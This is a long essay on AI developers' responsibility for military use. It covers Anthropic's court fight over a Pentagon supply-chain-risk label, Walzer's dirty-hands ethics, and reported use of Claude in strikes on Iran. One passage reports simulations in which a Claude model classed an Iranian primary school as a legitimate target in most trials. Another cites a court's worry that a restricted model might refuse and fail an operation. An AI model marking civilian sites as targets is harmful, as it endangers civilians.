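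The 2018 definition is broader than the older one, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate", which the majority read to include any deliberate control over how a product works. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and the majority noted that government users had run into such refusals more than once. The company's good intentions did not matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's statement that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

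The majority also rejected the argument that had persuaded Lin, that Anthropic could not reach into a model already running on Pentagon systems. The judges wrote that the Pentagon will need new versions, because it cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. This is true, but it applies equally to every other developer. The dispute was also about contractual prohibitions, which cannot make a model refuse anything. To connect those prohibitions with a failure in the field, the majority relied on the disputed Venezuela episode, which Michael had said raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

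Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon gave it no warning. Lawfare explains that the 2018 law ordinarily entitles a supplier to 30 days' notice and a chance to reply. Hegseth skipped this step, citing urgency. The majority treated any error as harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth declined to change his mind in June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read "manipulate" more narrowly. She observed, in excerpts in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026), that on the majority's reading a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. She thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts. In her view, the law therefore did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"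 that the government disliked. (The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.) She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

Her warning applies to OpenAI, which, by Sam Altman's account, keeps its own safety controls on the model it supplies. Under the majority's reading, those safety controls also count as control over how the product works. To designate OpenAI, a secretary would still have to find a significant risk, but would not have to find bad intent.

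Both rulings can stand because they concern different decisions under different statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. Anthropic is free of the older designation and of the order that contractors cut all commercial ties with it, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

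The difference in statutes cannot explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, since the First Amendment is the same in both. Lin thought that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism. The majority agreed that the criticism was protected but found that it had not caused the exclusion. They relied on the order of events, which is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it the July 2025 contract. The talks continued after Amodei published his long essay in January. Hegseth acted only when Amodei refused the contract term.

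The timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon, but weaker evidence that speech played no part at the end. Amodei's refusal was a public statement, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for the designation. The majority dismissed Hegseth's "pungent" language about virtue-signalling as a poor guide to whether the action was lawful. Lin put much more weight on what officials had said at the time.

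### What Anthropic does and why

The majority's sentence about what and why resembles Weber's criticism of the syndicalist, whose good intentions Weber did not accept as an excuse. The judges likewise gave no weight to intentions they readily called noble. A commander who might find that a model will not do what he needs faces the same difficulty whether its maker's motives are good or hostile.

The resemblance is limited. Someone who follows the ethic of responsibility has to consider all the foreseeable results, including those of giving in. The majority wrote that an overly restricted model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, while an unrestricted one might end up "hallucinating inappropriate targets for lethal military force". The judges did not try to compare these dangers. They wrote that in the American republic the president and the secretary of war must decide how best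 to balance them.

Weber divides responsibility in much the same way. The leader weighs the results and answers for them, and everyone below him is judged on whether they did what he required. But Weber's leader has to answer to someone. The court declined to examine the balance Hegseth had struck, which leaves Congress and the voters to hold him to account. Most of the evidence about how the Pentagon uses AI is secret, and both know less than the judges did.

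Henderson's dissent considers whether a company acts openly, which is separate from its intentions and the results. Weber's official is also supposed to object to an order openly, and would have no honour if he pretended to obey while quietly obstructing it. If George took the laboratory's job and secretly worked as slowly as he could, he would by this standard be much closer to a saboteur than Anthropic is, since Anthropic told the Pentagon exactly what it would not do. A rule that treats open refusal and secret obstruction alike gives companies less reason to be candid.

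### The rehearing request and Congress

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that it conflicts with Lin's ruling. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier supports part of the company's case in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (*Lawfare*, 2026). He writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while the record of what Congress said when it passed the law points to different threats.

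The request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win. Even a complete victory would only remove the designation. The Pentagon would not have to buy Claude again or accept either red line from anyone else.

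Congress could impose the red lines on the Pentagon, which would answer most of the objections to a company imposing them. Before the dispute, Congress had come closer to doing this for surveillance than for weapons. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from paying data brokers for the kinds of records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Amodei complained about this gap in the law in 2026.

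On weapons, Congress had mostly asked for information. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. The directive, reissued in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban any weapon outright. Congress required the Pentagon to notify it of changes, and later to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Under these rules, a developer that left the choice of weapons to elected government would be leaving it almost entirely to the Pentagon.

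## Dirty hands: crossing a line for good reason and answering for it

The American political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that a leader can sometimes make the best decision available and still commit a real moral wrong, for which he should answer. Walzer called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader says he has plunged his hands in "filth and blood" and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. If Walzer is right, an AI developer is sometimes not entitled to believe it did nothing wrong, whether it kept its red lines, weighed outcomes honestly, or left the choice to elected officials.

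Walzer was joining a debate about the rules of war that began with Nagel's essay on massacre. Nagel suggested that a person may face a choice in which every option is wrong. R. B. Brandt answered that careful calculation will always show at least one option to be right. R. M. Hare thought such conflicts arise between the simple principles people learn as children, and that harder thinking resolves them. Walzer took Nagel's side, but he also thought nobody would want to live under leaders who always refused to break a moral rule.

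### The ward boss and the bombs

In one of Walzer's examples, a decent candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who wants control of school-building contracts for the next four years. The candidate refuses even to discuss it. Some of his supporters back him because they think he does not make such deals, and he may wonder whether he is tempted for the sake of the cause or out of ambition. Walzer thinks he should accept if enough depends on the election. He also wants the candidate to believe afterwards that he is guilty, and not only to feel bad.

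The other example is a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. He travels to the colony's capital to negotiate with the rebels and finds the city in the middle of a bombing campaign. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, or probably knows, where several bombs set to explode within 24 hours are hidden in apartment buildings. The politician believes that torture is always wrong and angrily said so during his campaign. He orders the man tortured anyway, to save the people in the buildings.

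Walzer compared the politician with a soldier in St Augustine's writings who grieves over the killing he does in a just war. Augustine thought such killing sad but not wrong, so sadness was enough. The politician has wronged his prisoner and owes more than sadness. Walzer thought the politician could show that he was good enough for politics, and not too good for it, only by admitting and bearing his guilt.

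Utilitarians can deny that there is any guilt to bear. They can argue that each decision should depend only on its own circumstances, so a politician who calculates in good faith may make a mistake but cannot commit a crime. Walzer replied that people live under shared rules and constantly have to explain themselves to one another when they break them. Utilitarians can also treat the rules as summaries of past calculations, which people may set aside when a new calculation favors a different action. But people who break serious rules usually offer excuses as well as justifications, and to offer an excuse is to admit fault. When Hamlet tells his mother, "I must be cruel only to be kind," he expects kindness to result but doesn't deny that he is being cruel.

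A subtler utilitarian accepts that leaders should feel guilty, because guilt makes them slow to break rules that are usually worth keeping. Walzer pointed out that a leader who becomes convinced his guilt is merely useful has no reason left to feel guilty, so the feeling will probably fade and stop being useful.

### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer compared three ways of thinking about a good person who does wrong for political reasons. Machiavelli taught that a prince who wants to found or reform a state must learn "how not to be good", and that a prince who does bad things well earns power and glory. He did not say what the prince should feel or what penalty he should face, and Walzer complained that Machiavelli's hero has no inner life.

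In Walzer's reading, Weber's politician knows that using violence endangers his soul, uses it anyway and suffers inwardly for the rest of his life. Walzer admired this but did not trust it. The politician alone decides how much he must suffer, so nobody else can know how much he does, and some leaders who talk about their heavy hearts are hypocrites.

Walzer preferred Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, about terrorists in nineteenth-century Russia who kill and are ready to die for it. Their execution completes the act and clears them. He thought the demand for death extreme, but concluded from the play that someone who breaks a moral rule should pay a definite penalty, much as a protester who breaks a law on principle accepts the punishment. The state can punish the protester, but usually nobody punishes officials who break moral rules for the state's sake, and Walzer admitted that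 he could not name an authority to do it. In a footnote he mentioned Nozick's milder suggestion that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a duty to make reparations.

He wanted a penalty partly because politicians commit crimes that they only think are necessary, and without a penalty they will commit them too quickly and too often.

### The narrowing to supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) Walzer applied the idea to Britain's bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians. He argued that the bombing was justified early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory was likely and would have been a catastrophe, a situation he called a supreme emergency. He thought the bombing became simply immoral once the danger had receded, but it continued for several more years, until 1945.

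In a later essay, "Emergency Ethics", Walzer wrote that leaders may not dirty their hands when "anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake". Coady, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this a dramatic change. Neither of the 1973 examples would pass the new test, because neither a lost election nor a few bombs in apartment buildings would destroy a people.

On Walzer's earlier version, a developer might rightly break its own ban on autonomous weapons to save a few hundred people, as long as it accepted the guilt. On the later version, it could do so only if a whole community were about to perish. The future Amodei fears, in which an autocracy with powerful AI conquers its neighbours, would be terrible enough to qualify. But it is a forecast, whereas Britain in 1940 was already fighting the enemy it feared. Amodei's argument may justify building weapons in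 advance, but by Walzer's later standard it does not yet justify committing grave wrongs with them.

A company also cannot use the argument to protect itself. When Hegseth threatened to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, some commentators thought the company might not survive. Bankruptcy would have harmed its staff and investors, but Walzer's exception is meant to protect peoples, not companies.

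Coady questions even that, because he thinks Walzer confuses the survival of a community's members with the survival of its way of life. A foreign occupation can take away free speech and political rights without a massacre, and many occupied peoples have adapted and recovered. It isn't obvious that avoiding such an occupation justifies slaughtering innocent people. It also isn't clear why a state may kill the innocent to survive when a person or a family may not. Walzer conceded that he could not explain the difference without giving communal life "a kind of transcendence" that he did not believe it had.

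### Whether a right act can be wrong

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the problem of dirty hands was "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". In his view, a leader who faces two evils should choose the lesser one, and acts rightly in doing so. The leader will probably feel guilty, but that is different from being guilty.

Walzer's defenders can point to the tortured prisoner, who still has a complaint against the politician after the police have found the bombs. Nielsen can explain why the politician feels terrible, but he has more difficulty explaining what the politician owes the prisoner. He could answer that people sometimes owe compensation without having done wrong. A hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard should pay for the window, though nobody thinks she is guilty of anything. That seems right for the hiker, but it is less convincing for torture,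 because most cabin owners would have let her in if she could have asked, and no prisoner would have agreed to be tortured.

Coady objects that the idea of dirty hands looks contradictory, because its defender holds that the whole act, in its circumstances, is both wrong and right, not just wrong in one respect and right in another. One way to remove the contradiction is to say that morality forbids the act but something else, such as political necessity, overrides morality. Coady finds this coherent but possibly false. He mentions Hanna Levy-Haas, who recorded in her diary an argument she had as a prisoner in the Belsen concentration camp. A professor told her that morality no longer applied there because survival came first. She understood the idea but rejected it, because it meant betraying her principles to save her life.

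Another way is to place the conflict inside morality, between respect for rights and concern for results. Threshold deontology already does this, but it leaves nothing to feel guilty about, since an act past the threshold is permissible. A defender could reply that a rule may still create obligations after a weightier one has overridden it. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to drive a stranger to hospital still owes the friend an explanation. This reply preserves most of what matters in practice, including the penalty, but it gives up some of the paradox that Walzer wanted to keep.

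Coady also objects, more practically, that stories about dirty hands usually present the leader's situation as fixed, with bombs ticking and only the choice of whether to torture. But someone created the situation, and a leader who pleads necessity should work to prevent it from happening again. The politician in the colony could change the policies that caused the war and remove the officials who kept it going. If he makes no such effort, Coady thinks his appeal to necessity is unconvincing. Walzer could accept this without weakening his argument, and he would gain a test that is easier to apply than looking into a leader's conscience, because outsiders can see whether the leader changed anything.

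### Punishment and shared guilt

The philosopher Neil Levy and the political theorist Tamar Meisels object to the penalty Walzer proposes. Levy argues that people deserve blame only if they were free to act well. If the politician had to order the torture, he wasn't free to act well, and punishing him would be unjust. Punishment might also do harm, since a politician who expects prison may let the bombs explode. Meisels adds that it is wrong to punish someone for doing what the rest of the public wanted.

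Levy's argument depends on taking "had to" rather literally. Walzer's politician could have refused, as someone like Nagel or Levy-Haas might have, but he had no good alternative. Meisels's objection is harder to answer, because a public that benefits from a crime and then jails the criminal does look hypocritical. But Walzer's penalty need not be prison. A leader can resign, submit to an inquiry or compensate the victim without anyone declaring that he chose badly. Levy's fear that penalties will discourage necessary acts must also be weighed against Walzer's fear that without them leaders will too readily conclude that such acts are necessary. If false claims of emergency are more common than true ones, some discouragement is useful.

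Dennis Thompson argues that citizens in a democracy share the leader's guilt, because officials act on the citizens' principles and with their consent. David Archard reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to a division of labour. He argues that the public authorises politicians to do the unpleasant work of governing and cannot then disown it.

Coady replies that giving someone a job does not authorise every means of doing it. A creditor who hires a debt collector has not agreed to torture. Some citizens would also have voted against torturing anyone for any reason. He thinks citizens may still have duties afterwards. People can be responsible for repairing a harm without being responsible for causing it, and Stephen de Wijze suggests that all citizens should contribute to reparations, perhaps through their taxes. Even a dissenter can reasonably pay a share, as taxpayers do when a court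 orders their city to compensate someone the police injured.

### Whether a developer can have dirty hands

Suppose a developer forbids mass surveillance of its own country's citizens. The military says terrorists have hidden bombs in several cities and asks the developer to let its model read everyone's messages for one day. The executives believe the search is wrong but agree to it, and the police find the bombs. This case has the same structure as Walzer's second example. The executives break a principle for a good reason, and the search affects millions of people who did nothing to deserve it.

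In 2023, after fifty years of criticism, Walzer still described dirty hands as a problem for politicians. His reasons in 1973 were that politicians claim to act for everyone while also serving themselves, and that they rule over other people and use violence against them. A company does not govern anyone, but Walzer allowed that private people can get their hands dirty too. He also thought that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. The Google employees who wanted no part in war were in effect claiming this right. A company that seeks a defence contract has given up some of it, and has little reason to be surprised when it is asked to do something terrible.

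It is harder to judge whether a developer has dirty hands when someone else decides how to use its model. In Rubenstein's account, aid agencies have only "spattered" hands, because they do not intend harm as a means to a greater good. The executives who approve the one-day search are different, because they authorise an act they think wrong. If they permit only the analysis of foreign intelligence, and an officer misreads the results and bombs the wrong building, they are more like the aid agencies.

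Many real cases fall in between. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 targets using a model that identifies 99 per cent of them correctly. The developer can predict about ten wrong strikes, but not where they will happen. It does not intend the resulting deaths, and on the usual view of war, soldiers may accept some unintended civilian deaths if the military purpose is important enough and they have taken proper care. If the developer also took proper care, it does not have dirty hands in Walzer's sense. If it sold the model knowing that officers had no time to check the list, it was careless and did wrong, and a good cause does not make this a case of dirty hands.

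A developer may also say that it works with an army it distrusts in order to make the army behave better. Coady discusses a similar claim by Victor Tadros, who defends taking part in a war one knows to be unjust in order to make others fight it with more restraint. Coady doubts that one soldier could achieve much in an organisation built on obedience, and the soldier would be under constant pressure to kill people he has no right to harm. A leading AI company has more influence than one soldier, but if it gets no say in operations, as Altman told his staff, it has much less than the phrase "a seat at the table" suggests.

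A developer's guilt is harder to believe when it makes money from crossing the line. Walzer's politicians also gain power and fame when they succeed, so self-interest alone cannot disqualify a company from having dirty hands. But his candidate's reluctance showed that he took his scruples seriously. When a company drops a principle and receives a larger contract, outsiders cannot tell whether it was reluctant to drop the principle.

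Secrecy causes a worse problem. Walzer wanted leaders to express their guilt in public, because a public penalty reminds everyone that the act was wrong. The executives who approved the one-day search probably could not reveal it, and the people whose messages the model read would never learn of it. The company could at most confess to people with the necessary clearance, such as members of a congressional committee or the Pentagon's inspector general.

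A company also does not face voters. Its shareholders can replace the board, its engineers can resign and its customers can leave, but they can hold it to account in these ways only if they know what happened. Thompson's idea of shared guilt also applies differently to a company. Someone who pays for a chatbot to plan holidays has not meaningfully authorised the company's military contracts. Senior staff and directors who know the terms are much closer to accomplices.

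### A penalty for a company

Walzer asked for a "determinate" penalty, one with a definite size that the guilty person does not set for himself. A company's expression of regret therefore does not count, and neither does a donation it chooses after the event. A developer could commit in advance, in its contract or charter, that if it ever permits a use it has publicly forbidden, it will give up all revenue from that use, pay the people harmed, and allow an outside inquiry to publish whatever the law permits. The executives who approved the exception could lose a year's pay or their jobs. Otherwise, the shareholders would pay for a decision they had not made and probably had not known about.

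The amount matters because few crossings would come to light. Suppose a company earns $10 million from a forbidden use and has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. If it loses only the $10 million when discovered, it still makes $8 million on average. It would have to pay $50 million on discovery to remove the average profit. Levy would worry that so large a sum might stop a company from helping when the bombs are real. Requiring the company to report the crossing itself, to an official cleared to hear about it, reduces the problem. If it reports every time, giving up the $10 million removes the profit, and any further payment can go to the victims.

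For Walzer's penalty to work, its enforcer would need to be independent of the customer, such as a court or an arbitrator whom both sides had accepted before the work began. The government that asked for the exception is the obvious candidate to enforce it, but a company that abandons a principle at the Pentagon's request can expect to keep its contract. In 2026 the American government even penalized Anthropic heavily for keeping its two red lines.

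### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the hardest test so far of what a developer has to answer for. Several major news organisations reported from their own sources that American forces used Claude. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that US Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Washington Post, whose report appears in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), described Claude as central to the campaign and said the Pentagon could find it difficult to give up. Abiri lists similar reports by CBS and NBC, and notes that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said on the record in March that his company was still using the model. The National (2026) asked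 Anthropic and the Pentagon for comment in the first days of the war, and neither answered.

These reports make it very likely that Claude contributed to planning the campaign, but they contain much less detail about what it did. In WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails*, Heather Roff, who wrote the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI ethics, explained that Maven collects data from satellites, ships and intelligence agencies and displays it for commanders. When the interviewer asked how the military might have used AI in the strikes, Roff said she was speculating. No public account traces a particular strike to something Claude wrote.

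That includes the strike on the school in Minab on the first day. Most reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, and most of the dead were children. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working from old information. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and its own entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was still military. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reported that the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school.

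Bloomberg published a longer investigation in September, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed, so the newsletter's headline claims more than the officials did. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is compatible with Semafor's account, because software that reads an outdated record will recommend an outdated target. But the allegation is about Maven, which contains much besides Claude.

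The official findings would help to settle this. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July, but the Pentagon still had not published the findings in late October. According to EconoTimes, a United Nations mission had by then counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Amodei discussed the Minab strike in a Bloomberg interview in June. Manson and Chang (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike*, quote him as saying "we don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies and that military decision makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the strike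 "a really terrible thing to happen". The Russian state outlet RT, in *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, gives a fuller version of the quote, in which he added that "a human made that final call".

Both halves of this answer are probably true. Anthropic had no view into the classified network, and its ban covered only fully autonomous weapons. But the answer puts Amodei in the position of Augustine's soldier, who is sorry about something he does not think was wrong. Whether sorrow is enough depends on whether it was right to supply a model for target identification. The use fell outside Anthropic's two red lines, but that does not settle the question, because a use can be wrong even if the company has not forbidden it.

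Walzer's essay contains a better comparison for Amodei's ignorance. Armies sometimes give blank cartridges to a few members of a firing squad, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer has no objection if the soldiers rightly believe the execution is just, since the trick only spares them needless distress. It does not reduce their responsibility for joining the squad. But if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, takes part for some weightier reason, and finds comfort in the chance that his cartridge was blank, Walzer concludes that he never seriously believed in the prisoner's innocence. Similarly, Anthropic may never learn whether Claude had any part in Minab, but it knows that it agreed to help identify targets and has to answer for that decision.

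By the day of the strike, Anthropic could no longer reverse that decision, because it could not switch off the copies the military held. It had made the choice in the earlier contracts, when it accepted that it would not see the results. Anthropic might defend this choice with Amodei's argument that democracies need strong AI to survive. If it believed at the time that supplying a model it could not monitor was wrong but necessary, it has dirty hands. Nothing Amodei has said suggests that he believed this. He seems to have thought the arrangement was right, in which case the question is whether Anthropic was careful enough.

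The Pentagon's responsibility is larger and easier to describe. In Lawfare, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof holds the Pentagon responsible rather than the software. She recalls two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake", and she expected similar words about Minab. Such words express sorrow without admitting fault. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the staff cuts and the old images, there was fault, and it was not the kind Walzer excuses, because nobody chose to hit a school for the sake of something greater.

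Minab also limits what developers can claim was unforeseeable. In November, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reported on simulations by the testing company Vals in which Claude Opus 5.5 classed a primary school in Iran as a legitimate target in 69 to 72 per cent of trials. Because this was a newer model in a simulation, the result is not evidence of what happened in February, but it is evidence of what could happen in the next war. A company that supplies a model for target identification after such a result, without finding out why it happened, could not honestly call a similar strike unforeseeable.

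Coady demands that people change the circumstances that forced them to act as they did, and a developer can act on that demand whatever the outcome of the Pentagon's review. It could press for the review's release and help to pay for the families' losses without waiting for proof that its model contributed. It could also refuse to supply targeting work unless the contract requires the military to tell one of the developer's security-cleared employees whenever the model had a part in a strike that killed civilians. Anthropic is losing its place on the classified networks, so the companies replacing it are in a better position to ask for such a term.

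## What refusing and engaging have achieved

The replacement argument and the Pentagon's willingness to grant such a term both depend on how much influence a supplier has. A developer that refuses protects little beyond its own conscience if refusing never changes what an army does, and one that engages gains only a customer if working with the army never changes the terms. Few cases show whether either choice has an effect, and the military keeps much of the evidence secret.

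### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its analysts could not watch drone video as fast as the drones produced it. In June 2018, two months after the employees' letter, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new AI principles.

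Project Maven continued without Google, as Palantir took over much of the work and other companies took smaller parts. The blog Online Clipboard (2026) calls the protest "the Backlash That Didn't Stop Anything", which is fair as a description of Maven. Palantir's Maven Smart System has had Claude built into it since 2024, according to Futurism's *Killer Claude*. Another developer with red lines therefore took over part of Google's role a few years later.

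Google's refusal to continue the Maven contract in 2018 changed Google more than the Pentagon, and only for a time. In December 2022 Google accepted a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2025 it withdrew its pledge not to build weapons, took one of the four July contracts and supplied the first model on GenAI.mil. The Miami Herald reported that in spring 2026 hundreds of employees again wrote to Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject classified work because harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. Google signed an agreement for classified networks the same week. In 2018, by contrast, the Maven contract was tiny by Google's standards and no rival had just taken a similar deal.

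### Replacing Claude

Anthropic's position in February 2026 was much stronger than Google's had been. Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. An official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that for specialised government work "the other model companies are just behind". According to Scientific American, a switch would be slow because technicians have to remove each connection to Claude separately, and a new model has to pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system.

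The Pentagon found a willing replacement for Anthropic within hours, but putting the replacements to work took months. Fortune (2026) noted that Altman announced OpenAI's deal on the day he had publicly backed Anthropic for standing firm. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon began testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in early March with 25 "power users". *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran. Some units did not wait for the replacements. A Marine Corps colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (2026), in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Corps would use Maven without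 Claude.

In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies for its classified networks. DW listed them as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had bought xAI. Oracle brought the total to eight. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the agreements were not yet formal contracts. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the unclassified platform gained two more models at the end of August.

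On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

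Both men have reasons to describe the switch as painless. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than both, but the Pentagon has published no comparison. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was as productive as four hours on government systems. The official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, which could not run agents or read an inbox, so the remark is weak evidence about the models.

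Replacing Claude took about seven months. A Pentagon memorandum of 5 March had allowed 180 days, until the start of September, and the work finished a few weeks late. The military kept using Claude, including in a war, until the other models were ready, so it was never without a language model.

Anthropic's refusal did not change the terms the Pentagon wanted. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Michael still wanted software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The refusal did change how the Pentagon buys AI. Michael called relying on one model a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers, so the next developer that refuses will have much less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

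### The cost to Anthropic

Defense News reported in September that Anthropic estimated the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. According to McNamee in Capital Brief, defence technology companies had begun dropping Claude soon after Hegseth's post. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing warned investors that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce the company's revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the prospectus also lists the Pentagon as a risk. Companies include almost every conceivable danger in a prospectus, partly to avoid being sued, so these warnings give little idea of the size of the loss.

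The cost did not stop Anthropic from seeking a stock-market listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October, a month after the appeals court upheld the second designation. The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, less than one per cent of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in February, shortly before the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Some of the public rewarded the company. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) notes that Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the United States shortly after the designation.

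Anthropic's case doesn't show what would happen to another developer that refused. The main danger to Anthropic was Hegseth's order that every military contractor stop doing business with it, and a court struck the order down. A smaller company with no consumer product and several large defence customers might not have lasted until August. Even in Anthropic's case, nobody outside the company can say how much larger its business would be without the dispute.

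The government also kept dealing with Anthropic after the company refused two uses of one model, at least while the company had a product that others could not match. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a meeting on 17 April, six weeks after the designation, between Amodei and senior White House officials about working together on Mythos. It also cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Yet the government's interest in Mythos brought no concession on either red line.

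### The Göttingen declaration

In an older case, from West Germany, nobody did the work that scientists refused to do. In April 1957 the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, described tactical nuclear weapons as little more than a development of artillery, and his government wanted them for its new army. On 12 April eighteen leading nuclear scientists, among them Otto Hahn, Max Born and Werner Heisenberg, published a reply from Göttingen. They wrote that a single tactical weapon could do as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb and that a small country would be safest if it gave up nuclear weapons voluntarily. They all refused to help make, test or use such weapons, but said they would keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

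Adenauer met several of them five days later. His government then stated that it did not plan to build nuclear weapons and so had no reason to ask the scientists for help. In September his party won an absolute majority, and in March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. The United States supplied the warheads and kept custody of them. The declaration did not stop the plan that had prompted it, because the government did not need the scientists' help.

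West Germany never built its own nuclear bomb. The declaration may have contributed, since its signatories included many of the scientists a German bomb project would have needed. But Adenauer had already renounced the production of nuclear weapons on German soil in 1954, and his allies would have resisted a reversal. His defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, still discussed a joint project with France and Italy. Charles de Gaulle ended it in 1958, and his decision probably did more to stop the project than the scientists did.

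### The terms OpenAI obtained

The best test of engagement is the agreement that OpenAI reached on 27 February and published in part the next day. OpenAI said it had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

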